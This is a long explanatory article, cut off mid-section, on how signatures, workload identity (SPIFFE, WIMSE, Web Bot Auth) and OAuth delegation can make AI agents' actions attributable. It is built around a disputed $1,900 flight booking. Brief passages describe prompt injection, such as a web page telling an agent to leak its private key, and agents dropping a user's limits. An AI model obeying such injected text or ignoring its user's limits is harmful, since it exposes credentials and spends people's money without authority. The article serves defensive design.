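# Cryptographic signing and hardware attestation of AI agent actions as a basis for accountability

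## What must be recorded when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as booking a table, editing a shared document or paying an invoice. The system it acts on, such as a shop's website or a company's database, often cannot distinguish the agent from the person it acts for. Cryptographic signing and hardware attestation are two technical ways to address this problem. With signing, a party attaches to a message a value that only the holder of a particular secret key could have made and that outsiders can check. With attestation, a computer's hardware supplies evidence of what software the machine is running. The purpose of both is to let somebody establish what happened and who has to answer for it when an agent does something its user did not want.

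Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts an agent that a booking agency operates, and the agency's agent contacts one that an airline operates. Back comes a business-class ticket that the user cannot cancel. The user would like a refund but cannot find out which of the three agents was at fault. (The document is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft and the Task Force has not adopted it.)

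Suppose the ticket cost $1,900 and the user says they set three limits: economy class, refundable, and under $400. At least four explanations fit these facts. The user's agent may have shortened the request to "a flight on Friday" and dropped the limits before contacting the agency. The agency's agent may have received all three limits and ignored them. The airline's agent may have received a request for economy and sold something else. Or the software may have made no error, and the user asked for business class, regretted it, and now blames the agents. The record must be able to show this last possibility too, because a record that can only help the user will not persuade an airline.

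### Why ordinary logs do not settle it

All three companies keep logs. The airline's might hold a line like this one, also invented:

`14:02 UTC | account m.ortega | BOOK | business, non-refundable | $1,900 | OK`

The line would look exactly the same if Ortega had clicked the button, if Ortega's agent had done it, or if a thief had.

The cause is how people hand work to agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the common habits. People give the agent their own password. Developers give it an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who gets hold of the key can use it, so finding it in a log doesn't show who made the request. Other people run the agent on their own computer under their own user account, where it can do whatever they can do and the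 logs record its commands as theirs. Fisher and Galluzzo object that this undermines non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having signed something. Once an agent shares Ortega's account, Ortega can deny having made a genuine purchase, and the airline can hold Ortega responsible for one that Ortega never saw.

Identity engineers distinguish impersonation, in which an agent acts under the user's identity, from delegation, in which it acts under its own name and the record shows both parties. South (2025) reports in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often log an agent's call the same way as the user's own.

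In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% said their organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents run under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), and many organisations used several of these arrangements. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In a different Alliance survey, which another vendor, Strata Identity (2026), presents on its site, only 28% could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in every environment they run. Both surveys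 concern workplaces, and consumer services probably find this harder, since, as NIST notes, a company has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings.

Giving the agent its own login would correct the name in the log but would not change who keeps the log. In conventional logging, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes it, the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record. If the agency's agent dropped the "refundable" limit, the agency also produces the log showing what its agent received.

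A typical log entry records only that an action was executed ("payment executed", in Kühlewind and Birkholz's example) and has no link back to what the user asked for or approved. The records that do exist are held by different companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, while OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, separately noticed odd activity inside an evaluation it was running. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

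### Four questions

Going back over the four stories about the ticket and asking what evidence would decide between them gives four questions.

1. Who acted? The airline needs to know that an agent made the booking, which agent, and who operates it. Without that, the line naming Ortega is all anyone has.
2. On whose authority? Somebody has to show what the user permitted, and whether "economy, refundable, under $400" was still attached when the request reached the agency and then the airline. This is where the story of the careless agent parts from the story of the user who changed their mind.
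3. What software was running? The agency may say that it runs a well-tested agent that never ignores a limit. Perhaps it does, and perhaps someone swapped in a new model or a new set of instructions that morning. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware or software at all, and how anyone would enforce the tie.
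4. What happened? The agent's own account of the booking may differ from the airline's. The record worth having comes from the place where the act took effect.

Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the requirements slightly differently. They want records that link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, and they make evidence about the software optional. They are right to emphasise linking, because four good answers in unconnected files would not help Ortega much. In their sample record of an action, one entry identifies the agent that acted ("agent-42"), the user it acted for ("user-123"), the operation, and the permission in force. It also includes an identifier shared by every record of the same job, and a pointer to the earlier exchange that prompted the action. An investigator can use those two fields to trace the airline's booking back to the sentence the user typed. The field names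 are placeholders, but any workable scheme needs fields that serve the same purposes.

A shared identifier is only text, though, and anyone can type "agent-42" into a file. Making the entries hard to fake takes some cryptography.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a value chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that produce the same value. So if the agency stores the hash of the order it received, and someone later produces a different order, the hashes will not match.

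Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who made it. To identify itself, a party generates a key pair, which is two mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and it hands out the public key so that others can check them.

RSA, one of the three methods in NIST's standard, is simple enough to follow with toy numbers. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key the pair (33, 7). Suppose the hash of the user's order comes out as 4. To sign, the user's agent raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The remainder is 16, and 16 is the signature. The agency receives the order and the 16. It knows only the public key, so it cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33, and finds a remainder of 4. It also hashes the order for itself and gets 4. The two agree and the signature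 passes. In symbols, with *h* for the hash and *s* for the signature:

*s* = *h*⁷ mod 33, and the check is *s*³ mod 33 = *h*.

Now suppose someone at the agency changes "$400" to "$4,000" and the altered order hashes to 5. The signature still yields 4, and the check fails. With a number as small as 33 a forger could work out the private key in seconds, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the private key follows from the two factors. Real RSA keys use a product of two primes that runs to more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor on an ordinary computer in any useful time. (Real RSA also pads the hash before signing. And NIST does not expect the methods in this standard to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for anyone who means to rely on a signature decades from now.)

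The agency learns from the check only that whoever holds the private key matching this public key signed exactly these bytes. It does not learn whose key it is. NIST gives the example that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature would still verify.

A certificate shows who owns a public key. It is a small file that contains the key and the owner's name, and a certification authority, a body that both sides trust, signs it after checking who the owner is. The airline verifies the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the agency's public key from it to verify the agency's signature on the booking request. The airline still has to trust that the authority checked properly and that the agency kept its private key secret. Anyone who steals a copy of that key can produce signatures that no test can tell from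 the agency's own.

Even with a sound certificate and a safe key, a signature shows only that the order left the user's agent in that form and that nobody altered it on the way. If the agent misreads the request and signs an order for business class, the signature is still valid. It is very useful in Ortega's dispute because it clears the agency and the airline of having changed the order, but it doesn't show whether Ortega wanted business class.

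An access token is a short-lived credential that specifies what its holder may do on a service. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample token allows "agent-42" to write to a calendar service until a stated time, and names the user who gave permission. The server that issues a token typically signs it so that the service can check that it is genuine. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, so a thief can use a stolen token as easily as the agent can.

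Tokens also tend to be coarse. One that allows "book flights for this account" would have permitted the $1,900 ticket, even though the user cared only about the specifics of the booking. *Five Primitives* observes that a rule allowing an agent to reach a payments system does not specify which payments the agent may make, and that the difficult questions usually concern specifics such as the recipient and the amount.

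### Attribution, accountability and liability

Suppose the records are excellent and show that the agency's agent received all three limits and passed on none of them. This establishes attribution, which links an act to a party. Accountability means that someone has to answer for the act by explaining it, putting it right, or taking the agent out of service. Liability means that someone has to pay. People use the three words loosely, and security engineers add to the confusion by often using "accountability" to mean attribution. NIST's glossary, for example, mostly defines accountability as the ability to trace actions uniquely to an entity. A few of its entries also include the everyday sense. Under one, from a manual on handling secret keys, a person is answerable to an authority for loss or misuse. Another describes tracing activities to individuals who may then be held responsible for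 them.

The three questions can have different answers. The agency's agent dropped the limits, but an agent has no money and cannot feel remorse, so the agency has to answer for it. The company behind the user's agent may also have to answer if it picked an agency with a record of such mistakes. Who bears the $1,900 depends on contracts and consumer law, and it could be the agency, the airline, the card issuer or Ortega. Chocron and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define agent attribution as finding the operator responsible for deploying an agent, and they separate an operator's intent from whether it ultimately bears responsibility for the harm. Their method plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the language model to search its logs for that phrase. A match leads to a customer account but does not show what a user had authorised,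 so in the flight case it would answer the first question but not the second.

A court's decision about an AI agent may depend little on whether the agent identified itself, as a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows. Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, the short label by which a browser identifies itself to a website, that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an injunction the following March, but a federal appeals court lifted it on 4 August 2026. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court held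 that the user, not Perplexity, had therefore "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the main US anti-hacking statute. In September the court rejected a further request by Amazon and left the ruling in place.

Nobody in the case doubted that the assistant had navigated the site. With a signed identity, Amazon would have known this at the time, and more reliably than from a user-agent string, which any program can copy. But the judges would still have had to decide whose act it was in law. They decided this only for the federal anti-hacking statute and its Californian counterpart, and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other law, including tort law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on ascribing responsibility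 for AI agents.

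## Giving an agent a signed identity

Companies had trouble identifying software long before they had AI agents. A large firm runs thousands of programs, called workloads, on rented machines that are frequently replaced, and each program has to prove to the others that it is, say, the payroll service and not an intruder. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving each workload a cryptographic name, and SPIRE is the open-source software that implements it. Most proposals for identifying agents start from the fact that an agent is also a running program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources on standards, products and law. They rate SPIFFE as ready for production use and consider authentication, or checking who is calling, the most mature part of the field.

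### From start-up to the first signature

Suppose the booking agency runs its agent in a container, a sealed package of a program and the files it needs, on a rented cloud machine. The agency has installed a small SPIRE helper program on that machine. When the machine first started, the helper contacted the agency's SPIRE server and presented a document in which the cloud provider identifies the machine, under the provider's signature. (A security chip can supply stronger evidence at this step.)

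When the agent starts, it has no password or API key. It connects to the helper and requests an identity. The helper queries the operating system to find out which process is on the other end of the connection, which container that process belongs to, and which software image the container came from. It ignores anything the agent claims about itself. The agency's administrators have already registered a rule that gives the name `spiffe://agency.example/booking-agent` to a process from the image "booking-agent" in the production account. If the facts match the rule, the agent receives a key pair and a certificate, signed by the SPIRE server, that ties the public key to that name. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper supplies a new one with a new key well before it expires.

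Nobody typed a secret into a file, which removes the most common way of leaking one. But the name is only as informative as the rule behind it. Otsuka and colleagues write that a SPIFFE credential "authenticates the container and not the content". If the agency's agent loaded its instructions from a database that someone had edited that morning, the certificate would be the same.

The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is extending this approach to programs that call one another across company boundaries. Its basic credential is an identity token that ties a public key to a workload's name. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload-Proof-Token* (2026) forbids using this as a bearer token. With each request, the agent must also send a second, short-lived token, designed for that request alone and freshly signed with the agent's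 private key. The service checks the two tokens much as it would check a certificate and a signed message. A thief who copies the identity token from a log cannot use it without the private key needed to sign the second token.

These methods are good at keeping intruders out, but they can leave little evidence for a later dispute. Programs mostly use SPIFFE certificates to set up mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity. The agent signs only the opening exchange, and after that the two sides encrypt their traffic with a shared secret. The airline therefore knows, while the connection lasts, that it is talking to the agency's agent. But it cannot later prove to a judge what the agent ordered, because the airline also had the secret and could have written the order itself. A proof token is better because it ties the signature to a request. But the cabin class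 and price are in the body of the request, so the agent has to sign a hash of the body to protect them.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to fit these parts together for agents. Its six authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. It describes how to apply WIMSE and OAuth, the common standard for granting access, and defines no new protocol. According to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by the security vendor SecureW2, the March version calls fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and requires every agent to carry exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name. The WIMSE group has since adopted the work, which is still a draft. A version in the group's own name replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues in September 2026.

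### A signed request from a stranger

The agency's SPIRE server can certify the identity of the agency's agent to the agency's other machines, but the airline has no reason to trust that server. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, avoids this problem by relying on domain names, which the airline already uses to tell companies apart on the web. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

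Say the agency's agent sends the airline an order. The agent first writes out the parts of the request that it wants to protect, one to a line, and signs the resulting text. Slightly simplified, with the long values cut short, the text looks like this:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.airline.example
"@path": /bookings
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E...:
"signature-agent": "agency.example"
"@signature-params": (the list of parts above)
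   ;created=1796479320;expires=1796479380
   ;nonce="b7Qe...";keyid="kR4x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The method POST means the agent is submitting something, and the next two lines give the airline's host name and the page that takes bookings. The content digest is a hash of the order, which includes the cabin, the fare and the passenger. The "signature-agent" line gives the domain where the airline can find the signer's keys.

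The airline rebuilds this text from the request it received. It fetches a list of public keys from a fixed address on agency.example, picks the key that matches the "keyid" value, and checks the signature. It also has to hash the order and compare the result with the digest. Otherwise, it has verified a signature on a hash without checking that the hash matches the order.

An eavesdropper who recorded the request could try sending it again, which is called a replay, and Ortega could end up with two tickets. The two long numbers are times in seconds, 60 apart, so the airline rejects a copy that arrives more than a minute after the agent made the original. To catch a copy that arrives sooner, the airline records the nonce, a random value that the agent uses once, and refuses a second request that carries it. A copy sent to a different airline fails because the host name no longer matches.

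The signer chooses what the signature covers, and Web Bot Auth requires much less than this example includes. It requires only the host name, the "signature-agent" line if the request has one, the times, the key identifier and the tag. That is enough for a website to decide whether to admit an automated visitor, which was the original purpose, but not enough to settle Ortega's dispute. A minimal signature on a fare search would be equally valid on a purchase from the same host in the same minute. An airline that had kept only a minimal signature could therefore show that the agency's software had visited, but not that it had ordered business class. Any service that wants evidence of an order should require the signature to cover the digest.

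In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests with HTTP Message Signatures, and Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, began verifying such signatures. Practice inside companies lags well behind. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The first figure is lower than the one in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, which asked different questions of different people, but in both surveys most organisations do not treat agents as separate identities.

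### Identifiers, credentials and agent cards

The airline can learn from a domain name who operates the agent, but not whether the operator has a licence to sell tickets or whether the agent can do what it advertises. Several designs try to provide that information with two World Wide Web Consortium standards, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which do different jobs.

A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder can create without applying to a central registry. Software can use it to obtain the holder's public keys. Some identifiers point to a file of keys on the holder's website, so they depend on domain names, as Web Bot Auth does. Others encode the public key itself. Either way, an agent that signs with the right key proves that it controls the identifier. The airline can then recognise it as the same party that called last week, but a fraudster can quickly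 create a thousand such identifiers.

A verifiable credential is a statement that an issuer signs about the holder of an identifier. For instance, a trade association could issue one stating that the holder of the agency's identifier is a licensed seller. The airline checks the association's signature, then asks the agent to sign a random challenge with the identifier's key, which shows that the agent holds the key and did not merely copy the credential. The airline must still know the association and trust its checks.

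A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents of different companies. Agents that use it describe themselves in a file called an agent card, which lists the agent's name, operator, address, skills and accepted kinds of login. The operator can sign the card so that another company's agent can detect whether anyone has altered it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, A2A does no more than this and leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. If the agency's card advertises "books refundable fares" under a valid signature, then the agency wrote that, but the claim may still be false.

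Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, object to this reliance on self-description. In their design, each skill on the list is a verifiable credential from the skill's distributor, and each tool has one from its provider. Each credential names the agent's identifier as its subject, so a different agent cannot present it as its own. A buyer can also check that a skill needs no permissions beyond those the agent holds. This would stop the agency's agent from listing a skill it had never obtained, but an agent with a genuine booking skill could still ignore a refund condition.

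### What the name refers to

None of this settles what "the agency's agent" is. An employee who learns a new procedure is still the same employee, but an agent is a model, a set of instructions, some tools and a process on a machine, and the agency can replace any of these without changing the others. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent and the running workload, and warn that confusing them leads people to the wrong solution. The airline mostly deals with a company or a product, so there are at least four things "the agency's agent" could mean.

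| What the name refers to | In the flight case | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator or product | Whatever signs as agency.example | A new owner or a new domain |
| A model version | The language model behind the agent | Retraining or a new release |
| A configured agent | That model with the agency's instructions and tools | Any edit to either |
| A running instance | The process that handled Ortega's request at 14:02 | The end of the process |

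Ortega wants a refund, so Ortega needs the operator's name. To find out why the agent dropped the limits, the agency's engineers need its exact configuration. They may also need to know which instance acted, if one copy had picked up something odd earlier in the day.

Most existing names identify something at the top or the bottom of the table. A Web Bot Auth signature points to a domain. A SPIFFE name usually points to a service, and fifty copies of the agency's agent would normally share one name. Each copy has its own key and certificate, so an investigator can tell the copies apart if somebody kept the certificates. The layers in the middle of the table are harder to identify. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training data and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that it describes the model in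 use. They place most of the weaknesses in agent identity at the configuration level, where someone can corrupt the instructions, steal a credential or abuse a tool without altering the model.

In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues give each agent an identity card that binds the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, each with its own signature. An attacker who breaks into the agency's servers could therefore misuse the agency's agent, but could not pass it off as another developer's work or swap in a different code package under the same card. Zou and colleagues argue that SPIFFE, OAuth and decentralised identifiers each bind only one of these. InterSAGE describes an architecture and leaves proofs and performance measurements to later papers.

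In practice, many companies send their requests to a model provider over the network instead of running the language model themselves. If the agency does this, its code package is a wrapper around the provider's model, and the provider can replace that model without changing the package's hash or the card.

An agent's name can either stay the same when its model changes or change with it, and both options have drawbacks. If the agency moves to a new model on Tuesday and Ortega's ticket goes wrong on Wednesday, a stable name keeps the agency answerable on both days but hides the model change, which is the most likely cause. If the name were instead a hash of the model, instructions and tools together, every correction to the instructions would give the agent a new name with no history at the airline. A dishonest operator could then escape a bad reputation by moving a comma in the instructions.

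SpruceID, a company that makes digital credentials, proposed in a comment to NIST that an agent's identity should persist and belong to an organisation, while its permissions should be short-lived and specific to a task. That seems right, but SpruceID also wants the identity anchored to the hardware and software in which the agent operates, which makes persistence harder because software changes weekly. The simplest way to have both is to give the operator's agent one lasting name and record the versions of its model, instructions and tools as separate signed fields that may change daily.

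Agents also start other agents. The agency's agent might launch forty helpers, one for each airline, that compare fares for six seconds and then shut down. If they all sign with their parent's key, no one can later work out which of them dropped "refundable". The agency could give each helper its own name, such as `spiffe://agency.example/booking-agent/job-8841/fares-3`, and automated issuing is fast enough for this. But the helpers will be gone by the time Ortega complains, so their names are useful only if the agency kept a record of which job each helper belonged to and which agent started it.

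### Keeping the key away from the model

Whatever the name refers to, it is reliable only while the private key behind it stays secret, and language models are prone to leaking secrets. An agent reads web pages and emails written by strangers, and text in them can change what it does. If the agent can open the file that holds the key, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to paste that file into a form. According to NIST's August 2026 post, people often leave agents' credentials unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

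SPIRE reduces the danger because the helper can deliver the key into a program's memory, so nobody has to save it to disk. But many agents can run commands on their own machine, and such an agent could use a command to connect to the helper again and receive the key as text.

The remedy is to put the key in a credential component that signs on the agent's behalf and is separate from the planner, which works in natural language. Songbo Bu suggested this on the WIMSE group's mailing list in June 2026, in a discussion of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Even if a web page confused the planner, the credential component would still have a narrower job and its own rules to enforce. In the flight case, the planner would hand over a proposed order, and the credential component might refuse to sign anything addressed to a company that is not an airline.

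Zou and colleagues put the key in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can read. The agent sends the kernel a record of its next action and gets a signature back, so the key never enters the agent's memory. The signed records are also chained together so that later deletions can be detected. This design protects the key from the model and from most faults in the agent's own program. It protects the airline less, because the agency administers the machine and can change its kernel. Zou and colleagues say their design achieves non-repudiation without a trusted third party, but that claim holds against the agency only if something outside the agency's control, such as a hardware check, verifies the kernel. A steered agent can also get a bad order signed without seeing the key.

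Keys need replacing even when nothing has gone wrong. SPIRE replaces them automatically, a process called rotation, and keeps the same name on the certificate. To cut off a compromised agent, an administrator deletes its rule. The helper then stops renewing the agent's certificate, and a stolen copy stops working within the hour. In Web Bot Auth, the operator removes the key from the list on its domain, although a website that saved an earlier copy of the list may keep accepting the key for a while. If a decentralised identifier encodes its own key, changing the key also changes the identifier, so every credential issued to the old identifier has to be reissued.

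Retiring an agent also means closing its accounts on other systems. NIST's February 2026 concept paper considers several standards, including SCIM, which companies already use to create and delete staff accounts across many systems at once. SCIM does not handle authentication, but it could close all of an agent's accounts in one step.

Short-lived keys create their own problem for accountability. Engineers designed them for connections that last seconds, but Ortega may not notice the terms of the ticket for weeks. By then the certificate has expired, and the agency may have removed the public key from its list. To check the signature on an early December order in January, the airline needs to have saved the certificate or key with the order. It also needs reliable evidence that the agent signed while the certificate was valid. None of the schemes above saves these records by itself.

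### Agents that no company manages

SPIFFE works because the agency controls the machine, the helper and the rules. Ortega's own agent may run on a laptop under Ortega's user account, with no administrator to register a rule and no server that the agency would trust. If a company such as OpenAI hosts the agent, that company can sign its identity, but otherwise there may be no issuer.

NIST's concept paper on agent identity describes a project at its cybersecurity centre that covers agents inside an enterprise and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources. That leaves out this case, because the agency's agent is external to the airline and Ortega's is external to the agency. NIST asks the public, among other things, which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The centre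 plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples that it builds from commercial products.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of its authors. In a follow-up post in August, NIST argued that an agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also promised a sequel on design principles, which it published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

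According to the August post, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at ways to issue a consumer agent with an authenticator bound to its user's identity. NIST expects people to keep handing their passwords to agents until the secure method is also the easy one.

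## Recording delegated authority with OAuth

With a signed identity, the booking agency can tell which agent is calling, but it doesn't know whether Ortega allowed that agent to book anything. The usual way to find out is OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) gives the example of a money-management service that reads a customer's transactions at a bank. Agents mostly use OAuth in the same way.

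OAuth 2.0 dates from October 2012. Version 2.1 merges it with a decade of security amendments and drops the features that proved unsafe. Many newer specifications already require 2.1, although it is still a draft. The IETF working group published revision 16 in September 2026 and planned to submit it for final review in December.

### From request to token

Suppose Ortega has an account with the agency and uses an assistant that another company hosts at assistant.example. The assistant first makes up a long random string, called the code verifier, and keeps it to itself. It then sends Ortega's browser to the agency's authorisation server, the system that logs customers in and issues tokens. The link looks roughly like this:

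```
https://login.agency.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
  &scope=flights:book
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

"client_id" identifies the application, "redirect_uri" is the address the browser should return to, and "scope" is the permission the assistant is requesting. The code challenge is the SHA-256 hash of the verifier.

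Ortega logs in on the agency's own page, so the assistant never receives the password. The agency then shows a consent screen, which might read "Assistant wants to search and book flights on your account", and Ortega clicks Allow. The agency's server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived authorisation code in the address.

Web addresses can leak into browser histories or to another app on the same phone, so the code alone is not enough to get a token. The assistant sends the code and the verifier directly to the agency's server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received at the start. A thief who copied the code from the browser doesn't have the verifier and cannot work it out from the hash. OAuth 2.1 requires this check, called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which was not part of the core of OAuth 2.0.

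If the values match, the server returns an access token, which the assistant attaches to every request it makes to the agency. The server may also return a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. This is convenient for an agent that works while its user is asleep, but it also means that if Ortega clicks Allow in March, the assistant might still be making bookings with that approval in December.

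The agency now has a record that somebody logged in as Ortega and gave this application the permission `flights:book` at a certain time. This would defeat a claim that Ortega never gave the assistant access to the account. It would not help much with the dispute, because `flights:book` sets no limit on cabin or price. OAuth defines no scopes, so each authorisation server defines its own. Extensions can carry a cabin class and a price limit, but the basic flow does not require them.

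The agency makes this record itself, as it does an ordinary log, so it could produce the same evidence even if Ortega had never consented.

### Whose name is in the token

An access token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields. The field "sub", short for subject, identifies the user whose account is involved. The field "act", short for actor, identifies whoever is acting for that user. Here are two decoded tokens that would both let the assistant make the booking:

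| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | `https://login.agency.example` | `https://login.agency.example` |
| `aud` (service that may accept it) | `https://api.agency.example` | `https://api.agency.example` |
| `sub` | `m.ortega` | `m.ortega` |
| `act` | absent | `{"sub": "assistant-7"}` |
| `scope` | `flights:book` | `flights:book` |
| `exp` (expiry, in seconds) | `1796482680` | `1796482680` |

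With the impersonation token, the agency's log would contain this line:

`14:02 UTC | user m.ortega | BOOK | business, non-refundable | $1,900 | OK`

With the delegation token, it could contain this one:

`14:02 UTC | user m.ortega | agent assistant-7 | BOOK | business, non-refundable | $1,900 | OK`

If nobody stole the token, the second line rules out Ortega having clicked the button on the agency's website. But the agency gets that line only if its logging software copies the "act" field, and software written before agents were common may record only "sub".

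Many ordinary tokens also contain a "client_id" field, so even an impersonation token might show the agency that the request came through assistant.example. But one application can run thousands of agents, or several different ones for the same user, and "client_id" would be the same for all of them.

### Exchanging one token for another

To put the assistant's name in a token, the agency's server first has to learn it. A method for this has existed since 2020, well before the current agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a program hands in one or two tokens and receives a new one. (The standard's number is RFC 8693, and engineers often call it that.)

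Say the assistant already has a token that identifies Ortega, and a workload credential that identifies itself. It sends the agency's authorisation server these fields:

| Field | Required? | What the assistant sends |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | A fixed value that means "token exchange" |
| `subject_token` | Yes | The token that identifies Ortega |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | The format of that token |
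| `actor_token` | No | The credential that identifies the assistant |
| `actor_token_type` | Only with `actor_token` | The format of that credential |
| `resource` or `audience` | No | The address or name of the service it wants to call |
| `scope` | No | `flights:book` |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The type of token it wants back |

The server checks both tokens. Ortega's may contain a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for Ortega, and the server can compare this with the name in the assistant's token. If the checks pass, the server returns the new token, its type, instructions for presenting it and usually a lifetime in seconds. It must also state the scope granted if this differs from the scope requested.

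The agent's place in the record therefore depends on an optional field. If the assistant leaves out "actor_token", the server has no second identity to include, and the result is impersonation. Even when the assistant sends both tokens, the server's own policy decides whether the new one will name both parties. An agency that wants to know about agents has to configure its server to insist on this. ("act" can also list earlier actors, for jobs that pass through several agents.)

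Jones and colleagues also note that the exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Ortega cancels the original token at 14:01, the new token may keep working until it expires. An investigator who finds the new token in a log may be unable to tell which token the assistant exchanged for it, unless the authorisation server recorded the exchange.

### Naming the agent on the consent screen

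Token exchange does not specify how the assistant got the token that identifies Ortega, and nothing in the exchange shows Ortega which agent will be acting. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, tried to fix this by adding the agent to the ordinary consent flow. Both work at WSO2, which makes identity software.

They distinguish the client, the application Ortega is using, from the actor, the agent inside it. Their August 2025 version adds two parameters. The first is "requested_actor", which the application includes in the link that sends Ortega to the agency, so the link above would gain a line such as `&requested_actor=assistant-7`. The agency's server checks that it recognises this agent. The consent screen should then name the application, the agent and the permissions.

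When Ortega clicks Allow, the server ties the authorisation code to Ortega, the application and the agent. The application sends the second parameter, "actor_token", when it redeems the code. This parameter contains a credential that identifies the agent, and the server compares the name in it with the one Ortega approved. If the application asked Ortega to approve assistant-7 and then tried to use assistant-9, the server would refuse. The token that the server issues must have an "act" field.

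This is the most direct record so far of whose authority the agent had, because it shows that Ortega approved this particular agent. But Senarath and Dissanayaka say that the server "MAY" display a consent screen, which in internet standards makes the screen optional, and they don't specify how an agent gets its credential. The name on the screen also has to mean something to the user. "Assistant-7" would mean little to most people, and the operator could replace the model behind it the next day without asking for consent again.

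The first version of Senarath's draft, from May 2025, called the parameter "requested_agent" and needed a new type of request. The August version renamed the parameter and went back to the standard request, which makes the design easier to add to existing servers. The draft expired in February 2026 without further revision, and no working group had adopted it.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal from April, argues that the existing specifications supply useful parts but still no consistent way to represent an actor, so companies fall back on their own conventions. Under the proposal, "client_id" would identify the registered application, "sub" the party whose authority is in use, and the "sub" inside "act" the party using it. McGuinness also wants a field that classifies each party, so that software can distinguish, say, a person from an agent.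 A shared convention would help an airline that deals with agents from fifty companies a good deal, because its investigators would otherwise have to learn each company's own.

### When an employer gives the consent

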